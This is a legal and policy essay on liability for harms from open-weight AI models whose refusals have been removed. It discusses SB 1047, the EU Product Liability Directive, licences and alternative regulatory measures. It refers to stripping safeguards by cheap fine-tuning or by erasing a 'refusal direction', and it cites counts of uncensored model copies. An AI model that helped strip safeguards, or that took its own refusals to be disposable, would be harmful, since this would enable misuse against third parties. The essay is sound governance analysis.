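English and American courts often hold that a person's responsibility for harm ends when someone else freely and deliberately does wrong. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife is not responsible for a stabbing committed with it. On this view, a developer's responsibility ends when an adult chooses to remove a model's refusals and use it for a crime.

Courts make an exception when someone had a duty to guard against the wrong that another person committed. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. A supporter of developer responsibility can compare a model's refusals to a lock and argue that a developer that knows the lock comes off easily shouldn't rely on it to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

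But the decorator had a contract with the victim. A developer usually has no relationship with a stranger whom a modified model harms, and courts are much slower to recognise duties towards strangers. A legislature would probably have to create such a duty. It could instead protect developers from lawsuits, as the US Congress did for gun makers in 2005 when it blocked most suits over criminal use of their products.

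The argument best supports a limited duty before release. A developer should find out what its model can do without safeguards and withhold the weights if the risk is unreasonable. The argument is a much weaker reason to hold the developer liable for every crime later committed with a modified copy.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers to explain how they tested for the risks of later modifications to their models. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Its definition of a modification expressly included removing safeguards.

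They would also have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or "materially enabled" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Enabling a harm would have been enough, even if someone else committed the crime. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a kind of marginal-risk test.

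Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner counted as the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^19 calculations, less than a millionth of that threshold. The EU's threshold also excludes jobs this small, but unlike the EU's rules, SB 1047 required the original developer to consider what people making smaller modifications might do.

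The final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning stayed below the limit on calculations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out copies fine-tuned for less, which are nearly all of them. A copy whose refusal direction someone had erased still counted, because changes other than fine-tuning had no minimum cost. The omission was probably a drafting mistake. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version in which the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar figure, and the legislature may have added the figure to this clause as well as the ones where it belonged.

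Critics feared that SB 1047 would end open releases, because nobody can control published weights. Its sponsors had partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish their models after safety tests. thezvi stresses in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care never meant preventing all harm. Still, reasonable care might well have meant keeping a model's weights private if the model would be very dangerous with its refusals removed, and this was arguably the bill's purpose.

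Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models according to their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no comparable duty of care for modified copies.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer by showing that its product was defective and caused the damage, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems.

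Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December, so the older rules still apply to models released before then, such as GLM-5.3.

Anyone who "substantially" modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. There is no computing threshold. Where product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, the change must meet two conditions:

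- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee; and
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk. But a careful developer will have foreseen the removal in its risk assessment, so on a literal reading the change may not count as substantial. The modifier might then avoid liability because the developer was careful. A court could prevent this by relying on the preamble, which gives a looser test, or by treating the modifier as the developer of a separate product.

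Suppose a hobbyist removes an open-weight model's refusals and uploads the result for free. A toy company puts it in a talking doll, and the doll encourages a child to do something that injures her. Her parents can claim from the toy company, as the doll's manufacturer, but not from the hobbyist, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

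It is much less certain whether they can claim from the original developer. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially, even though the download is free. If so, the open-source exclusion would not protect it. But the company would still have a defence if the defect probably arose after the release.

That defence fails if the modification happened within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component just by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but open licences usually go further and expressly permit modification. A court might therefore reach the strange result of holding the most permissive developers responsible for the most modifications.

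The parents could also argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. If a court agreed, the hobbyist's part in the injury would not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive rejects the broken-chain defence for defective products. Its preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. But the parents would find it hard to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect lasting safeguards when no developer knows how to make a model's refusals last.

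Many victims of modified models would get no compensation. Only individuals can claim, so a bank could not recover its losses from a cyberattack. A breach of privacy is not enough for a claim, so a woman shown in a fake nude picture could claim only if she had suffered medically recognised psychological harm.

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful model to a phone charger that explodes. The comparison fits a model that fails on its own better than one that someone else has modified. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. In *Is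 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility along the supply chain.

### What a licence can do

A developer can use the licence for its model weights to forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards. Companies with lawyers and reputations to protect tend to respect such terms. A breach also gives the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to take a copy down.

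To sue someone for breaking the licence, the developer would have to identify them and show that they had accepted its terms, which someone who found a re-uploaded copy may never have seen. It could sue for breach of copyright instead, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a program rather than a person set the numbers. It might also struggle to prove a loss, because the harm usually falls on somebody else.

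No developer appears to have won a public court case against someone for removing an open-weight model's safeguards. Use restrictions don't seem to deter many people either. Meta attaches them to its Llama models, yet Llama accounted for 52 per cent of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs could trace to a Western model family. Terms for closed models work better because the developer can close an account without going to court, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear.

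A licence can't remove the developer's own liability. The EU directive forbids contract terms that limit what an injured person can claim, and SB 1047 would have prevented developers from shifting their liability to users.

### The case for open release

Defenders of open release say that a heavy duty on developers would take away outside researchers' access to model weights, which many kinds of safety research require. The TamperBench tests and the discovery of the refusal direction both depended on this access. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

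Open weights also help companies compete and keep data private. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing. It also doesn't have to send these conversations to Alibaba, so they are much less likely to end up in China.

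The remaining argument is that if only a few companies hold the best models, those companies and their governments have the power to decide who may use them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Neither the department nor Anthropic could have withdrawn a model that customers had already downloaded.

These are strong reasons to publish most models, but weaker ones to publish every model, however dangerous, because researchers and small companies can do a great deal with weights that are some months behind the best. Free weights also do not always make a company independent. DoorDash, the food delivery firm, told investigators that replacing one Chinese model could take six months.

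### If one country holds back

Restraint by American developers may send their users to Chinese models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees examined whether American firms had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They found that no American developer offered an open model with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility as the Chinese ones. DoorDash alone had used 25 Chinese model families.

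People who remove safeguards have also turned to Chinese models. 10a Labs found that in early 2024 only 1 per cent of new uncensored models and copies on Hugging Face came from Chinese originals. The share reached 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and later stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. The researchers think people chose these models because they were widely available. This suggests that people who want an uncensored model will use whatever is available, but it doesn't prove that American restraint caused the shift.

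A single company's precautions may prevent little harm if an attacker can get a similar model elsewhere, in which case p₀ and p₁ in the negligence formula are almost equal. But this applies only to models that already have open equivalents. A company with a clearly better model can still delay its misuse by withholding the weights.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that anyone can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee also describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These break-ins are better evidence of real harm from open models than any laboratory test, but they aren't evidence about modified models, because the attacker may have used the original.

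The House chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. The chairs' main recommendations, listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026), are an American open-weight initiative, records of which models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

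These measures would reduce dependence on China much more than they would reduce misuse. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would not stop a criminal from using them, and people could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model just as easily. Records of what each product contains, however, would help a victim find out whose model had caused the harm.

### Other places to put the duty

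The table compares a duty of care on developers with four alternatives.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care before release | Developers within the law's reach | Use a foreign developer's model |
| Duties on hosting sites and large repackagers | A few sites and accounts | Move to other sites, open new accounts or share files directly |
| Identity checks for fine-tuning services | The services and their customers | Give false details, or fine-tune an open-weight model at home |
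| Compulsory insurance | Developers and firms that are already liable | Publish anonymously or from abroad |
| Withholding the most capable weights | Developers that agree or have to comply | Wait for another developer to publish a similar model |

Hosts and repackagers are attractive targets for regulation because three accounts made half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. But only 6 per cent of one account's output was uncensored models, so a duty to inspect every file would fall mostly on harmless work. The product liability directive contains a lighter rule that lawmakers could adapt. If an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The rule extends to some online marketplaces but probably not to a site that only offers free downloads. A similar rule for hosts would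 give them a reason to find out who their biggest uploaders were.

Identity checks work best for closed models, because customers can fine-tune them only where the developer allows it. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters record a customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, but only if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The duty would have applied only to clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 calculations a second. At that speed, the 10-million-token job on a model with 400 billion weights would take about a quarter of a second. A check that covers only customers using enough computing to train a leading model will therefore miss almost everyone who removes refusals.

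Developers have little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring, so insurance depends on liability. If developers were liable, an insurer could charge less for a model that had passed a worst-case test. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of $500 million in damage is an expected loss of $500,000 a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher. But insurers have almost no past claims to estimate that chance from, and the damage from a very large disaster could exceed any policy's limit. The EU directive doesn't make insurance compulsory, although the Commission must report on whether it is available. For now, Reed Smith advise companies to check whether their existing policies cover the new claims.

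Withholding the weights is the only measure here that completely prevents modification, until someone steals them. It also has the greatest drawbacks, so it makes sense only for models whose worst-case tests show a serious danger that existing open models don't already pose. How long it delays attackers depends on what other developers release. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposed such limits, withholding American weights would delay attackers for longer, but companies like Airbnb would lose their source of free upgrades.
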